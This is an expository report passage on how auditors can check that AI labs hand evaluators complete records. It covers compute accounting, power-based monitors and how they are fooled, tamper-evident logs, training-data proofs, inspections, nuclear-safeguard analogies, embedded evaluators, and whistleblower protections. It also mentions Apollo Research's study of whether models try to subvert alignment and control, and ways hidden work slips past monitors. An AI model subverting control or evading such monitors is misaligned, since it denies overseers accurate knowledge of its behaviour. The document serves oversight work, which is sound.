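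| What the auditor has | Hidden computation not ruled out, as a share of the machine's capacity |
|---|---|
| A power reading and a check of the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The above, plus a re-run of the declared work | 0.34 |
| The above, if any hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads they measured | 0.071 |
| The above, with a narrower range for background power use | 0.059 |

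The first figure can exceed 1 because the machine's capacity is measured in the declared number format, and some other formats run faster. It is a worst case, but Kimpson and colleagues got 0.41 past the meter in an experiment. The lower figures also assume that the auditor can observe the chip's clock speed, and no method for this is ready for use. If the auditor can't observe it, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend these results from one chip to a data centre. If the best figure carried over, it would amount to about 4 million of the 72 million chip-hours in the example.

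The pattern of electricity use over time may reveal more than the total. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test using a current sensor attached to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Software learned only from current readings taken while the chip was idle or a small language model was answering requests. It detected all 188 episodes of model training hidden among this permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain.

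This check can also fail because of incomplete information. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference recordings altogether, the alarm sounded almost constantly while the chip was idle, which an auditor would soon notice. But when idle time was missing from only one of the two sets of recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. Kimpson recommends testing such a monitor with training it should detect. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip is doing something unlike the declared work, and that could be a climate simulation.

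### Comparing the account with other records

To explain the remainder of 3 million chip-hours, the auditor can turn to records that people created for other purposes:

| Source | What to compare it with | What the auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | Total chip-hours available | The lab rented chips that are not in its account |
| Experiment tracker, where researchers record the settings and results of each run | Declared training and experiments | A run that is not in the package |
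| Code repository | Evaluation reports | Code for a virology test that has no report |
| Public statements | Declared models and results | A conference talk about a model the lab did not declare |

Suppose repair logs show that broken chips account for 0.7 million of the missing chip-hours. The auditor then finds, in the experiment tracker, a training run of 1.5 million chip-hours that staff abandoned halfway and did not think worth declaring. The request covered abandoned runs, so the evaluator should have received its checkpoints and any tests of them. The auditor could not have learned any of this from the compute account alone, but the missing chip-hours gave them a reason to look.

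The remaining 0.8 million chip-hours are well within the measurement error. With errors of this size, the true figure could still be more than 3 million, so this result does not show that the lab has declared everything.

Mismatches often have innocent causes. A cloud company may bill for chips the lab reserved but never used, or its billing month may start on a different day. Researchers also commit code for tests they never run.

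The lab's staff can usually edit the tracker and the repository, so an auditor also needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed them.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect changes to a record, though it doesn't prevent them. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. It should be infeasible to work out the file from its hash, or to find another file with the same hash.

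A lab can use a hash to commit to a document without revealing it. On January 10, say, the lab sends the regulator the hash of its plan for a virology test, including which result it will treat as the main one. In March it hands over the plan. The regulator hashes the file, and if the hash matches the one from January, nobody has changed the plan since. If the document is very short, such as the word "passed", the lab should add a long random number before hashing it, or the regulator could work out the content by hashing "passed" and "failed" and seeing which one matches.

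A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many records into one. The tree below uses two-digit hashes and a toy rule for combining them, so readers can check it by hand. The rule adds three times the left hash to seven times the right hash and keeps only the last two digits.

| Log entry | Hash of the entry | Hash of the pair | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test A started | 12 | 51 | 48 |
| 2. Result of test A | 45 | | |
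| 3. Test B started | 73 | 85 | |
| 4. Result of test B | 38 | | |

For the first pair, 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, so its hash is 51. The second pair gives 485, so its hash is 85. Combining 51 and 85 gives 748, so the hash at the top of the tree, called the root, is 48. The lab sends only the root to the regulator.

If someone later rewrites the result of test B, its hash might change from 38 to 60. The hash of the second pair then becomes 39 and the root becomes 26. The regulator still has the old root of 48, so it can detect the change by comparing the two. With two-digit hashes, an altered log would have the right root by luck about one time in a hundred, but with SHA-256 the chance is negligible.

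The lab can also prove that an entry is in the log without showing the others. For entry 4, it supplies the entry and the hashes 73 and 51. The auditor hashes the entry to get 38, combines 73 with 38 to get 85, and combines 51 with 85 to get 48, which matches the root. In a log with a million entries, the lab would need to supply only 20 hashes.

To detect deletions, the auditor checks that each new version of the log contains the previous one. Suppose the lab adds four more entries, whose combined hash is 17. The new root should be 63, because 3 × 48 + 7 × 17 = 263. If it is, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. A log that people can add to but not otherwise change is called append-only. This check protects an entry only once the regulator has received a root that covers it, so the lab should send a new root often, perhaps every hour.

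### Intact logs can still be incomplete

These methods support two of the three claims that an auditor would like to make about a log:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Nobody altered an entry | The entry's hash leads to the root that the regulator holds |
| Nobody deleted an entry | Each new root incorporates the old one |
| The log contains every real event | Only the way in which events get into the log |

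If researchers run a test and nobody logs it, every hash will still match. In Theodoro's experiments with AI agents, about 7% of actions appeared in none of three sources. A Merkle tree built from those incomplete logs would have passed every check.

Events are more likely to reach the log if nobody has to remember to enter them. For example, the software that assigns jobs to chips could write an entry before it starts each job. A test would then be missing only if the software failed or someone ran the test on a machine the software does not control.

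Compute accounts can partly test the third claim. If the chips did 5 million chip-hours of work that the log does not record, the log is incomplete, even if all its hashes match. Brundage and colleagues include detailed compute accounts and tamper-evident logs in their two highest assurance levels.

### Proof of training data

An early proposal, by Shavit in 2023, combined hashes with chip inspections. Each AI chip would occasionally save a hash of the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in its memory. The lab would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. An inspector could then check that the declared run produced the weights on the chip. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that they knew how many each lab had.

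Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of the chips. For a company with 100,000 of them, Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run within 30 days:

| Size of the run, in operations | Inspections a year |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (Google's PaLM, 2022) | 2,980 |
| 10²⁵ | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 |

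Sampling is much better at finding a large training run than at finding a single memo, because the run leaves evidence on many chips. Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA has for nuclear inspections, could monitor ten million chips worldwide for training runs of 10²⁵ operations.

Shavit called this a high-level design and did not build it. The design leaves out consumer chips and many older AI chips, and it has to exempt some newer ones, because nobody had a reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing. Nobody had built all the hardware by late 2026, when Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant monitoring software for chips did not yet exist.

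*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the transcript part of the problem, which is how to check that a lab has truthfully declared what it trained a model on. In its method, the lab first hashes all its training data and uses the result to set the order in which the model is trained on the data. Changing even one document would produce a completely different order, so the lab can't easily substitute another dataset afterwards.

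They also found that language models briefly remember the data they have just seen better than other data. An auditor can test for this at each checkpoint with a 1% sample of the declared data, using about 1.3% of the compute of the original training. In experiments with a small version of GPT-2, this check revealed when the declared data included documents the model had not trained on.

Undeclared data is the more important omission for a forecasting evaluator. The memory test cannot detect it, because an auditor can't test a model on documents they don't know about, so the auditor has to repeat part of the training instead. Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code equal to 5% of the data in one segment of the training. When they re-ran the segment with only the declared data, the resulting weights differed noticeably. But the method can miss small additions in a few segments,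 and it does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and the data does not exist in advance. This gap is serious because labs now rely heavily on such training.

Later work has tried to close some of these gaps. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), earlier statistical checks could usually show only that a model had trained on particular data. The paper introduces a method for showing that a model did not, which is closer to what a completeness audit needs. Other researchers use zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In one such system, ZkAudit, a developer commits to a dataset and model, proves that training on the dataset produced the model, and can later prove its answers to an auditor's questions about either (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). Choi and colleagues had rejected cryptographic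 proofs as impractically slow, and *OVIG* (2026) still describes them as costly and hard to use for routine training of large models.

These proofs all concern a model the lab has declared, so the auditor still needs to account for the rest of the lab's chips.

### An auditor in a box

Labs may be reluctant to give outsiders the data that these checks require. In 2026, researchers released a prototype called "auditor in a box", which answers an auditor's questions about private data without showing them the data. A language model that anyone can download and examine plays the auditor's role. It runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware also certifies which program is running.

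1. The lab and the auditor agree on a plan that specifies the inputs, every prompt and piece of code, and the permitted outputs. Both sign it.
2. Each side encrypts its data so that only the box can read it.
3. The box checks that the auditor's question falls within the plan, and then runs the agreed steps.
4. The box releases only the agreed output, which can be as little as one yes or no.

An auditor could use this to ask every week whether the lab is training models on their own chains of thought. METR might have found such a check useful in 2025, when Anthropic had to correct its first answer about how training had affected the chain of thought. If the model in the box raises a false alarm, the lab can submit evidence to clear itself, and an append-only log records every appeal, including failed ones.

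The developers distinguish two kinds of proof. A positive commitment proves that a stated process is running, and the box can provide this. A negative commitment, which they also call a completeness statement, proves that nothing else is going on. The box can't provide this alone, because it has no information about systems that send it no data. For example, a weekly "no" to the question about chains of thought might be true of the connected training system but false of another.

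They would therefore give a human auditor broad access to the lab, to decide which questions are worth asking and to connect the box to the systems the lab really uses. The auditor would have to return periodically, because a lab keeps changing its systems. A box might go on returning accurate answers about a training system that most teams had stopped using months earlier. The developers think an auditor with access to the whole system can provide the negative commitment. That seems too strong, because the auditor may not know about every part of the system.

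The prototype can run its example plans on real secure hardware, but the developers say it is not yet secure. In the demonstration, anyone can sign in as either side and see both sides' data, and a restart may erase that data. Nobody with a reason to break the protections has tested them. Even a finished version would depend on secure hardware, which has known weaknesses, and on the judgement of the model inside it.

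### What none of these tools record

Conversations and paper notes use no AI chips and never enter a log. Small experiments can also run on unmonitored machines, such as a personal laptop or a university's computers. Even for a declared run on a metered chip, the account shows only the computing power used, not what the researchers noticed or how worried they were. To find out about any of this, an auditor has to visit the lab and talk to its staff.

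## What can inspectors and employees find that the records do not show?

When someone prepares a package of records for an inspector, a relevant record is missed if that person overlooks it or chooses to leave it out. An inspector who visits the lab can choose what to open, sit beside an ordinary researcher, look at the systems that person uses, and ask about any that the lab has not declared. For example, a bookmark for an unfamiliar dashboard can be a very good lead to an undeclared system.

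The inspector should also choose whom to interview. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report relied partly on an open call for volunteers, who may differ from people who would rather not talk. Picking names from the staff directory avoids this problem, especially if the inspector adds people who recently left or changed teams. Interviewing people separately lets the inspector compare their accounts before anyone can adjust theirs.

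Short notice gives digital records only limited protection, because anyone can delete a folder in seconds. Notice mainly gives the lab time to remove the remaining traces, such as backups, and to agree on what to say. A regulator could require the lab to suspend all deletion from the moment it learns of a visit.

### Following one message to a missing test

Suppose that in April 2028 an inspector visits the lab developing GPT-7 and reads a sample of the biosecurity team's messages. One from March 3 reads "Heron rerun is worse, keep it off the tracker until Thursday". None of the evaluation reports in the lab's package mentions Heron.

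The obvious next step is to ask the person who wrote the message, but the question would reveal what the inspector has found. It is safer to collect the records first. The inspector asks the lab to preserve everything the team produced from January to March, without mentioning Heron, and then looks for traces of a test:

| Where the inspector looks | What is there | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
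| Job records | An 80 chip-hour job on March 2 with no matching report | The job crashed |
| Code repository | A folder named Heron with 120 questions about growing viruses | Someone wrote the test but never ran it |
| Contractor's invoices | Two payments for grading 120 answers | The answers came from another model |
| Storage | An empty results folder in a researcher's personal directory | The researcher was freeing up space |

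Each explanation is plausible, but it is unlikely that all four are true. The matter is settled by a backup from March 4, which holds two sets of graded answers from GPT-7 checkpoints. The first run had 37 useful answers out of 120, and the second had 66.

The inspector has waited until now to interview two researchers and their manager, one at a time. The inspector first asks each of them which tests the team ran that quarter. One researcher lists Heron without prompting and adds that the manager thought the grading was too generous. The other researcher and the manager both leave it out, and the manager calls it a software check when the inspector brings it up. This looks bad, but the second researcher may have been on leave that week, and the manager may have a poor memory for code names.

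The inspector can test the complaint about grading by having another contractor grade the same answers. If the new count is 61, the alarming result stands. If it is 35, the result is less worrying, but the lab should still have supplied Heron, because the request covered every evaluation anyone started.

If one test ended up in a personal directory, others may have too, so the inspector also needs to search those directories in full. Most leads will be less productive than this one, because people at labs give code names to many things besides tests. An AI model could do the first pass by listing every apparent test name in the messages and flagging those without a report.

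### Correct and complete nuclear declarations

Nuclear inspectors have the longest experience of looking for what a declaration leaves out. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree to let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material to make weapons. Each state declares its material and facilities. The declaration is correct if the listed material is where the state says it is, in the stated amounts. It is complete if it leaves out no material or activities that the state should have declared.

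Until 1991, inspectors concentrated on whether declarations were correct. They counted fuel, took measurements, and put seals and cameras on stores at declared sites. The agreements also allowed special inspections elsewhere, but the agency rarely used this power and had little information about where to go.

This approach missed Iraq's work on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the country's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha, and accounted for the declared material, but they did not routinely enter the other buildings there in which some of this work took place.

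After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. That June, Iraqi guards kept a team out of a military site while trucks left from another part of it. The inspectors photographed the trucks, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. The trucks were carrying equipment for separating uranium isotopes with large magnets. Iraq admitted its enrichment programmes in July. In September, another team found documents about weapon design in Baghdad. When the inspectors refused to give the documents back, Iraqi officials held them in a car park for four days.

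The earlier inspections had been fairly accurate about the material they covered. To find the rest, the inspectors needed permission to go elsewhere and information about where to go. Much of that information came from government intelligence and from people who had left Iraq. Even with the right to open any system, an auditor of an AI lab would also need tips about where to look.

### Checking South Africa's past

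South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, after running an enrichment plant for years without international inspection. The IAEA had to check whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made. The government let inspectors go well beyond the declared sites and gave them the plant's old operating records.

Inspectors can check past production because enrichment doesn't create uranium-235. It only moves the isotope from one batch of uranium to another, so the amount that went in has to equal the amount that came out:

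$$F x_F = P x_P + W x_W$$

*F*, *P* and *W* are the masses of the feed, the enriched product and the depleted waste, and each *x* is the share of uranium-235 in that batch. In an invented example, a plant used 100 tonnes of natural uranium, of which 0.711%, or 711 kg, was uranium-235. It declares 300 kg of product at 90%, which contains 270 kg of uranium-235. The other 99.7 tonnes are waste at 0.44%, which contain about 439 kg. The total is 709 kg, so about 2 kg of uranium-235 is unaccounted for.

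This is reassuring only if the waste measurement is accurate. If the waste is actually 0.415% uranium-235 instead of 0.44%, another 25 kg of uranium-235 is missing. The IAEA treats that amount, in highly enriched uranium, as possibly enough for a bomb, so a small error in measuring the waste can hide the kind of loss inspectors are looking for.

In South Africa, the inspectors' first calculations left an apparent discrepancy. After more work on the plant's records and waste, the agency considered it reasonable to conclude that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declaration. The calculation concerned events more than ten years old.

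In September 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found no evidence that South Africa's declared inventory was incomplete. Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The declared stock included the uranium from those weapons, so the inventory could be complete without showing that the material had been used in them. The agency then added weapons specialists to its team, visited the former weapons sites and questioned people who had worked on the programme.

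An AI lab could similarly declare every model it now has without mentioning a more dangerous one it deleted last year, so a regulator that wants to know about past models has to ask about them.

### What the 1997 protocol added

In 1997, the IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that give inspectors more information and wider access. It binds only the states that accept it. The equivalents for AI labs in this table are suggestions:

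| What the protocol added | How it helps inspectors | Possible equivalent at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations about research and key equipment, even where no nuclear material is present | A secret programme needs both before it can produce anything | Declarations about chip purchases and research contractors |
| A description of each building on a nuclear site | Inspectors can ask about the other buildings | A list of all clusters, cloud accounts and messaging systems |
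| General plans for nuclear development over the next ten years | Inspectors can compare later activity with the plans | Planned training runs |
| Access to places on a site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours during certain visits already under way | A state has less time to remove equipment | Same-day access to any system |
| Environmental sampling in more places | Tiny particles can reveal past enrichment | Examination of backups and deletion records |

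The protocol does not allow the agency to use these powers to check everything. The agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the extra information. If it has a question about a declaration, the state usually gets a chance to explain first. Inspectors choose where to go based on inconsistencies between declarations, satellite images, trade data and their own findings. The Heron inspector worked in much the same way.

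The agency's annual conclusions depend on the access it has. For a state with an ordinary comprehensive agreement and no protocol, the agency concludes only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For a state with both, it may conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, once it has found no indication of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. It doesn't reach this stronger conclusion for every state with a protocol, because the evaluation can take years. Even the stronger conclusion is a judgement from the available evidence, since inspectors have not searched the whole country.

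### Where nuclear safeguards are a poor guide to AI labs

A secret enrichment plant leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but a virology test of an AI model may leave only a file and a few messages. Copying a model's weights doesn't reduce the original, so nothing like the uranium equation can show that a copy has gone missing. Compute accounts are the nearest equivalent, but they reveal only large training runs. Labs also change much faster than nuclear plants, so a list of systems could be out of date by the next visit.

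In other ways, inspecting a lab should be easier than inspecting a state. A national regulator can have legal powers over a company that the IAEA lacks over a state. In 1993, North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites after the agency's analysis contradicted the country's account of its plutonium production. A court could order a company to open a building. Lab employees can also leave, join a competitor and call a journalist at far less risk than a scientist in Iraq faced.

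### Evaluators inside labs

Most inspectors visit and leave, but in 2026 several AI labs agreed to try something closer to the system for the largest American banks, where government examiners work on site. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that an outside test of the finished model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a lab uses a model, and an evaluator who receives only the model can't check things like whether the lab's monitors cover every internal deployment.

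In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and then OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes how METR had already tried this on a small scale, when David Rein, the researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors, worked inside the company.

A coalition of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum replied with an open letter on September 18. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter called for evaluators to have:

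- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors
- direct access to the board
- freedom to publish their results
- protection from retaliation

It also asked each lab to admit several evaluators with different specialities. The Forum's members include METR and an institute founded by Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some of the people setting these conditions therefore hoped to do the work themselves, and they knew from experience which restrictions cause trouble.

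Under Anthropic's October arrangement with METR, six METR staff received company equipment and office space, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. They had roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian-language coverage of the announcement (2026). Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. This may prove the most useful part of the arrangement for finding omissions, because an employee might mention over lunch a test that nobody thought to put on a list.

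OpenAI followed on November 16 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Its terms were narrower:

| Evaluator and lab | Size or length | Agreed access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools; open conversations with staff | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
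| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models; selected alignment tests; many transcripts; safety documents | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; some staff | OpenAI can request redactions; limits on using what employees say |

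Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the group's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give the complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The list of refusals should be valuable to an auditor checking whether the evaluators had complete information, since it shows where they wanted to look and couldn't.

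The rules about employees are more worrying. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee approaches Apollo without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee could hardly report an omission quietly under this rule. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Without those messages, an inspector would never have learned about Heron.

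Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). There is a reasonable case for checking remarks before publishing them, because employees can be wrong, but independent proof is hardest to get when the records are missing.

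In response, OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise, but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. In one part of the programme, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run, including looking for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed.

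### The dispute over Apollo Research's access

Apollo Research wants to find out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to examine whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

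By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about how much of this Apollo could do. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment "to be one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during discussions. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements.

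Chen's word "initial" may explain some of the disagreement. OpenAI divided Apollo's work into two stages and detailed only the access for the first, so it may have meant to add more access later. But Meinke was describing the full scope. If Meinke is right, Apollo could learn something about whether training encouraged subversion in one model, but very little about the other three questions. A finding of no subversion would then apply only to what Apollo could examine, just as the IAEA's old reports on Tuwaitha were accurate only about the places inspectors visited.

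Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced in November and insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's remit. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company had "leaned into safety". As of December 5, Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating.

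Outsiders know about this disagreement because OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Under the terms of METR's four-lab pilot, a company that disliked the scope could have left without the public hearing about it.

### Laws that protect employees who report omissions

Employees often know about records that an inspector would not think to ask for, but they can lose their jobs for reporting them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied fraud cases at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their job significantly changed.

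California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers from punishment for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

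The act covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer who maintains the storage system, could know about a deleted test and not be covered. An omission from an auditor's package also isn't necessarily a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. California's general whistleblower law protects employees more broadly when they report suspected illegality to the government. It would therefore be easier to protect employees who report a deliberate omission if a law required labs to give evaluators complete records.

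Federal protection for whistleblowers depends heavily on what they report. Securities law protects people who report suspected securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and SEC rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop them. A report about a missing safety test might qualify if the company had misled investors about the test, but many such reports would not. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report serious AI dangers even if the lab has broken no law.

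From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the act. The directive also covers contractors, former workers and job applicants, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true. When someone suffers a penalty after reporting, the employer must show that it had another reason for the penalty.

Some labs have their own policies. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith. It also recognizes employees' right to report to government agencies, and has run an anonymous line since 2024. Its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, so an employee who suspects senior managers of hiding a test may prefer an outside channel. AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers,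 called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier lab, and noted that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published theirs.

### Paying for information

A bounty can compensate employees for the risk of reporting. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, so someone whose information leads to a $50 million penalty could receive $5 million to $15 million.

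Dyck and colleagues found some evidence that such rewards work. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

A bounty for reporting omissions at AI labs would have to be large. $50,000 will not tempt a researcher whose shares are worth several million dollars and may lose value when the omission comes out. The regulator should pay only after an auditor confirms a material omission, or people will report every missing file. It should also refuse to pay anyone who caused the omission, or an employee could hide a test and report it later for the reward.

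### What silence from staff is worth

A lab might argue that its records must be complete because hundreds of people work there and none has complained. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that someone has deliberately left out a test. Each employee who knows about it has a 10% chance of reporting it. How much silence should reassure the auditor depends on how many people know and what they have in common:

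| Who knows about the omission | Chance that nobody reports it | Suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people, deciding independently | 73% | 7.5% |
| 50 people, deciding independently | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 50 people, with a 50% chance that a shared fear silences them all | 50% | 5.3% |

The lab's argument is strongest in the middle row, but it requires that many employees know about the omission and that each decides independently whether to speak up. Their decisions may not be independent, because employees of one company share managers, contracts and often a financial stake in its success. In 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI had in effect made departing employees choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement that never expired and giving up their vested equity. OpenAI apologized, dropped the condition and told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. While the condition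 lasted, former employees' silence was very weak evidence that nothing had been left out.

NPR reports that in 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reasons for the firings, colleagues may now hesitate to help an evaluator.

The argument also fails for accidental omissions. The researchers who ran Heron know that the test exists, but they probably don't know what the lab sent to the evaluator, so they don't know there is anything to report. An auditor can fix this by showing employees an index of the supplied records for their own team and asking what is missing. Their answers are much better evidence than silence, because a direct question forces someone who knows about an omission to mention it or lie to an official. Many people who would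 never volunteer the information would also refuse to lie about it.

### The costs of letting inspectors in

Labs reasonably fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, since an inspector who understands a new training method could pass it on without copying any files. Nuclear inspections raise a similar problem, and the 1997 protocol lets states use "managed access". A state might cover a control panel or restrict the route through a building, as long as inspectors can still resolve their question. A lab could likewise let an inspector use a lab computer to confirm the date, purpose and results of a training run while hiding the code that describes the method.

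Hackers also target outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models in March and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses. If evaluators work only on the lab's own machines, less material leaves the lab.

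But that solution might let the lab see what the evaluators open and search for. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy just as labs do, and looks at cryptography and special hardware as ways to provide it. The need is especially clear in a search for omissions, because someone at the lab who sees an inspector search for "Heron" on a company laptop knows which files to delete.

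Evaluators can also depend on the lab. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace and approves each member of the team. The two organizations will also decide together on the terms of a larger assessment in 2027. A group that hopes to return has a reason not to press the lab too hard. Money can make this worse. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. A regulator could collect a fee from every lab and assign the inspectors itself.

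Short visits are cheaper and create less dependence than a permanent team, but inspectors can easily miss things. Suppose a lab runs an undeclared system for 30 days in a year. If inspectors make four one-day visits on random dates, there is a 29% chance that at least one falls within those 30 days. With twelve visits, the chance is 64%. The inspectors would still have to notice the system. A permanent team would be present on all 30 days, but its members may be more inclined to believe the lab's staff after sharing an office with them for a year.

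## How can an auditor check that the evaluator received and used the material?

Suppose the lab developing GPT-7 does supply Heron, the virology test in which 66 of the model's 120 answers were useful. The forecast could still come out as if nobody had run the test, because the report has to get through four stages before it can have any effect:

| Stage | How the report could get lost | Check |
|---|---|---|
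| Export from the lab | The export software skips personal directories | Compare item counts and hashes with a signed manifest |
| Loading into the evaluator's environment | A results table saved as an image becomes a blank page | Plant marked records in the lab's systems and count how many arrive in readable form |
| Retrieval by the evaluator | The evaluator searches for "virus", but the report uses only the code name | Ask a question that only the report can answer |
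| Use in the forecast | The evaluator reads the report but gives it no weight | Rerun the forecast without the report |

Small losses compound. If each stage loses 5% of the important records, only about 81% of them affect the forecast.

### Comparing the package with a manifest

A manifest lists every item in the package with its size and hash, and someone senior at the lab signs it. The auditor counts and hashes the files that arrive. Suppose the manifest lists 10,000 files, 9,991 arrive, and 9,986 of those have the right hash. Nine files got lost on the way and five changed. The five changes may be harmless, because converting a spreadsheet to another format changes its hash. The auditor should therefore compare the hashes before anyone converts any files.

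The lab writes the manifest, so a perfect match reveals nothing about files that are missing from both.

A file can also arrive intact and still be unreadable to the evaluator. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a test based on US government accounts going back to 1793, many of them scans of old printed tables. Misreading the pages was among the main causes of wrong answers. After the files are loaded, an auditor can recount the pages, table rows and messages, and compare the figures on a sample of pages with the originals.

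### Planting records at the source

An auditor can test the whole route from the lab's systems to the evaluator by planting harmless records at the source. For example, the auditor adds 50 records, each containing a unique invented phrase, to the lab's experiment tracker, document store and chat. After the next export, the auditor searches the evaluator's copy for the 50 phrases. The staff who run the export must not know which records are planted.

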